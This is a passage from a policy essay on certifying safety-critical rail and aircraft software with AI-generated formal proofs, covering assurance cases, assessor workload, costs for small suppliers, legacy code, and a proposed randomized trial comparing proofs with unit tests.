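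Developers usually present such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim to the facts supporting it. For the brake function, the top claim might be that the train brakes whenever it exceeds the limit. The supporting claims would be that the contract is right, the code meets the contract, the compiler preserved the code's meaning and the sensor is accurate enough. Readers can easily see if any of these claims lacks supporting evidence.

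An assurance case can also be persuasive and wrong. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case was supposed to identify this kind of hazard. An official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

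Supporters reply that the Nimrod case failed because nobody tried hard to refute it. A regulator could appoint someone to attack each argument and require the developer to publish the answers. That would help, but AI makes this choice riskier because models are very good at writing plausible English. Only a careful reader will notice if a model invents a plausible step in an English argument, whereas a proof checker would reject an invented step in a proof.

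A first attempt wouldn't require changing any regulation, because a supplier could propose an assurance case based on the Overarching Properties as an alternative to DO-178C for one product. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case for the whole system, and rail standards have a similar requirement, though both also have detailed rules for the software.

### Whether assessors can keep up

Every choice except the first depends on people who can judge a specification. If reviewing each contract takes 20 minutes, the 3,315 functions in Airbus's three products would take 1,105 hours, or 138 working days. If cheap proofs led to twenty submissions of this size a year, reviewing every contract would take 12 or 13 full-time specialists. Assessors don't normally read everything, so the supplier's own reviewers would do most of this work and the assessor would examine a sample.

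An assessor can measure how good those reviewers are by planting errors. Suppose the assessor secretly alters 20 contracts before the review, and the reviewers find 16 of the alterations, or 80%. If they also find 40 genuine mistakes, there were probably about 50, and about ten remain. This assumes that genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably too optimistic, but it gives the assessor a rough estimate in a few days rather than months.

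Suitable people are scarce. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that universities can no longer keep researchers in this field because companies pay many times their university salaries, and that there are hardly any courses on writing specifications. They want hundreds of millions of dollars for shared definitions of processors and programming languages, along with the tools and training to use them. Both are academics in the field and would benefit from the money. But certification authorities have to recruit from the same small group, usually on government pay.

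AI can help assessors read the contracts. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AI systems for certification were among those demonstrated in Cologne in September. A model that reads every contract and flags the suspicious ones would make an assessor's sample much more useful. If authorities used it to replace specialists, they would be relying on unverified output, which EASA's own paper advises against unless the tool is qualified.

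### Small suppliers

Cheap proofs should help small companies, which could never have hired a team like the one that verified seL4. But some costs don't depend on how much code a supplier has. Every supplier needs evidence for the checker, a method for showing property preservation, and at least one person who understands specifications.

If these cost $500,000 for a first project, the supplier breaks even at 20,000 lines, because a proof without any unit tests saves $25,000 per thousand lines on the figures above. A company with 200,000 lines would save $4.5 million, and one with 5,000 lines would lose $375,000. The numbers are only illustrative, but any fixed cost favours large suppliers.

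Guidance would lower that cost for everyone, and so would a qualification kit for the checker that several suppliers could share. A requirement to use proofs would raise costs for a company with little code, unless authorities exempted it or the kit was cheap. A move to assurance cases could also hurt small suppliers. A company without its own certification experts can at least learn what to do from the list of objectives in DO-178C, though many complain about the standard's length.

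### Old code

Authorities rarely apply new standards to train and aircraft equipment they have already approved. A new rule about proofs would therefore affect existing software mainly when someone changes it.

Proving old code correct is harder than proving new code correct, even with AI. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that many older languages have no precise definition of what their programs mean, and that the people who knew what the code was for may have left. C has similar problems. According to Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, one part of the GCC compiler treats a pointer as a plain number, while another also considers how the program obtained it. The two treatments are incompatible, so no single definition of C fits the whole compiler. Proofs about machine code, such as those for xv6, avoid this problem.

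Size may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. According to the same post, proof effort grows with the square of the code size, because the parts of a large system interact. A system ten times as large as seL4 would take 100 times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. In its forecast, AI would make such work three to ten times faster over the next few years. By the earlier estimate of labour per line, the xv6 proof has already beaten that forecast. Besides, the square law applies to proofs about whole systems. Airbus proves one function at a time, so twice as many functions should take roughly twice the effort.

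The missing intentions are a more lasting problem. A contract that an AI system derives from an old function will copy any mistake in it, so engineers could more safely use such contracts to identify questions about what the function should do. They can also turn a contract into a program that checks recorded behaviour, which Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend doing before attempting any proof. If a contract for the brake function does not match recordings from real trains, someone should find out which is right.

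Attempts to prove old code correct will also find bugs, as Claude did in the libraries it verified. An operator then has to decide whether to change approved software. Getting the change authorised can take years, and the change could introduce a new fault. Authorities would need a policy on which bugs justify that delay, because without one operators might prefer not to look for bugs.

### Running tests and proofs side by side

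Counting the errors that tests catch but proofs miss could settle much of the disagreement about dropping tests. A supplier can run this trial now, under the existing rules, by submitting its tests for certification credit as usual and adding proofs.

1. Reviewers approve a contract for each of 6,000 functions. Nobody may change a contract afterwards without recording why.
2. A computer divides the functions at random into two groups of 3,000.
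3. In the first group, an AI system writes the proofs, and engineers fix any faults this reveals. Separate engineers then run unit tests on the proved functions, on the real computer.
4. In the second group, the engineers test first and fix what they find. The AI system then tries to prove the tested functions.
5. The testers work from the English requirements and don't see the contracts, so that a mistake in a contract has a chance to show up.
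6. A panel decides the cause of each late discovery: the code, the contract, the compiler, the checker or the test itself.

The trial compares what each method finds after the other has finished. Suppose the tests find nothing in the proved functions, while the proofs find 15 faults in the tested ones. That would be strong evidence that proof is the better check for functions like these. If neither finds anything, the supplier could choose the cheaper method. Without the tested group, a lack of test failures in the proved functions might mean only that the programmers had made no mistakes.

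What does it mean if the tests find no defect in 3,000 proved functions? Let *p* be the proportion of proved functions with a defect that the tests would reveal. The chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on *p* follows in the same way as the one for failure-free test hours:

```
(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05,    so    p ≈ 3.0 / 3000 = 0.1%
```

The engineers could then say with 95% confidence that no more than about one proved function in a thousand has such a defect. A few failures would raise the limit:

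| Defects found in 3,000 proved functions | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

The limit applies only to defects that the tests can find. Engineers can measure what share the tests find by planting faults in copies of the functions. If the tests catch 80% of the planted faults, the limit for all similar defects rises from 0.10% to about 0.125%.

The cause of a defect can also matter more than the number of defects. A sound proof should make a coding fault of the relevant kind impossible. If the panel found even one such fault, some part of the trusted base would have failed, and every proof that relied on that base would be in doubt until engineers found the faulty part.

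A clean result would justify dropping most unit tests for functions of the same kind, as long as the supplier kept the same checker, compiler and way of reviewing contracts. It would give CENELEC a reason to relax its mandatory grade under those conditions. It would not justify dropping integration tests or tests on the hardware, since the trial ran only unit tests. It also would not establish a failure rate per hour. In a product with 3,315 functions, a limit of 0.1% still allows about three defective ones, and one defect in the brake function could be worse than fifty in the cab display.

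The result would also be hard to apply to other suppliers. If all 3,000 functions went through one compiler and one checker, they would count as only one observation of whether a combination of tools is reliable. Spreading them over ten suppliers with different tools would help, but even if all ten results were clean, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 26% for the share of tool combinations with a serious problem. Bringing that below 5% would take 59 clean results, each from a different combination.

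A trial like this is affordable because the supplier already has to pay for the unit tests that the rules require. If the functions average 30 lines, all 6,000 come to 180,000 lines. Testing them at 20 lines a day would cost about $8.1 million, and AI usage at $5 a line would add $900,000. The supplier would also have to pay for the contracts and the panel.

A trial comparing proofs with unit tests has a partial precedent. In the 1990s, developers of SHOLIS, a British naval system that advises crews on whether a helicopter can safely land on a ship, used both methods and reported that the proofs found faults more efficiently. But they had a professional interest in proof, and they didn't divide the code at random or reverse the order of the two methods. An authority that wants a result other suppliers can rely on should help design the trial and agree before it starts which results would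 earn credit.
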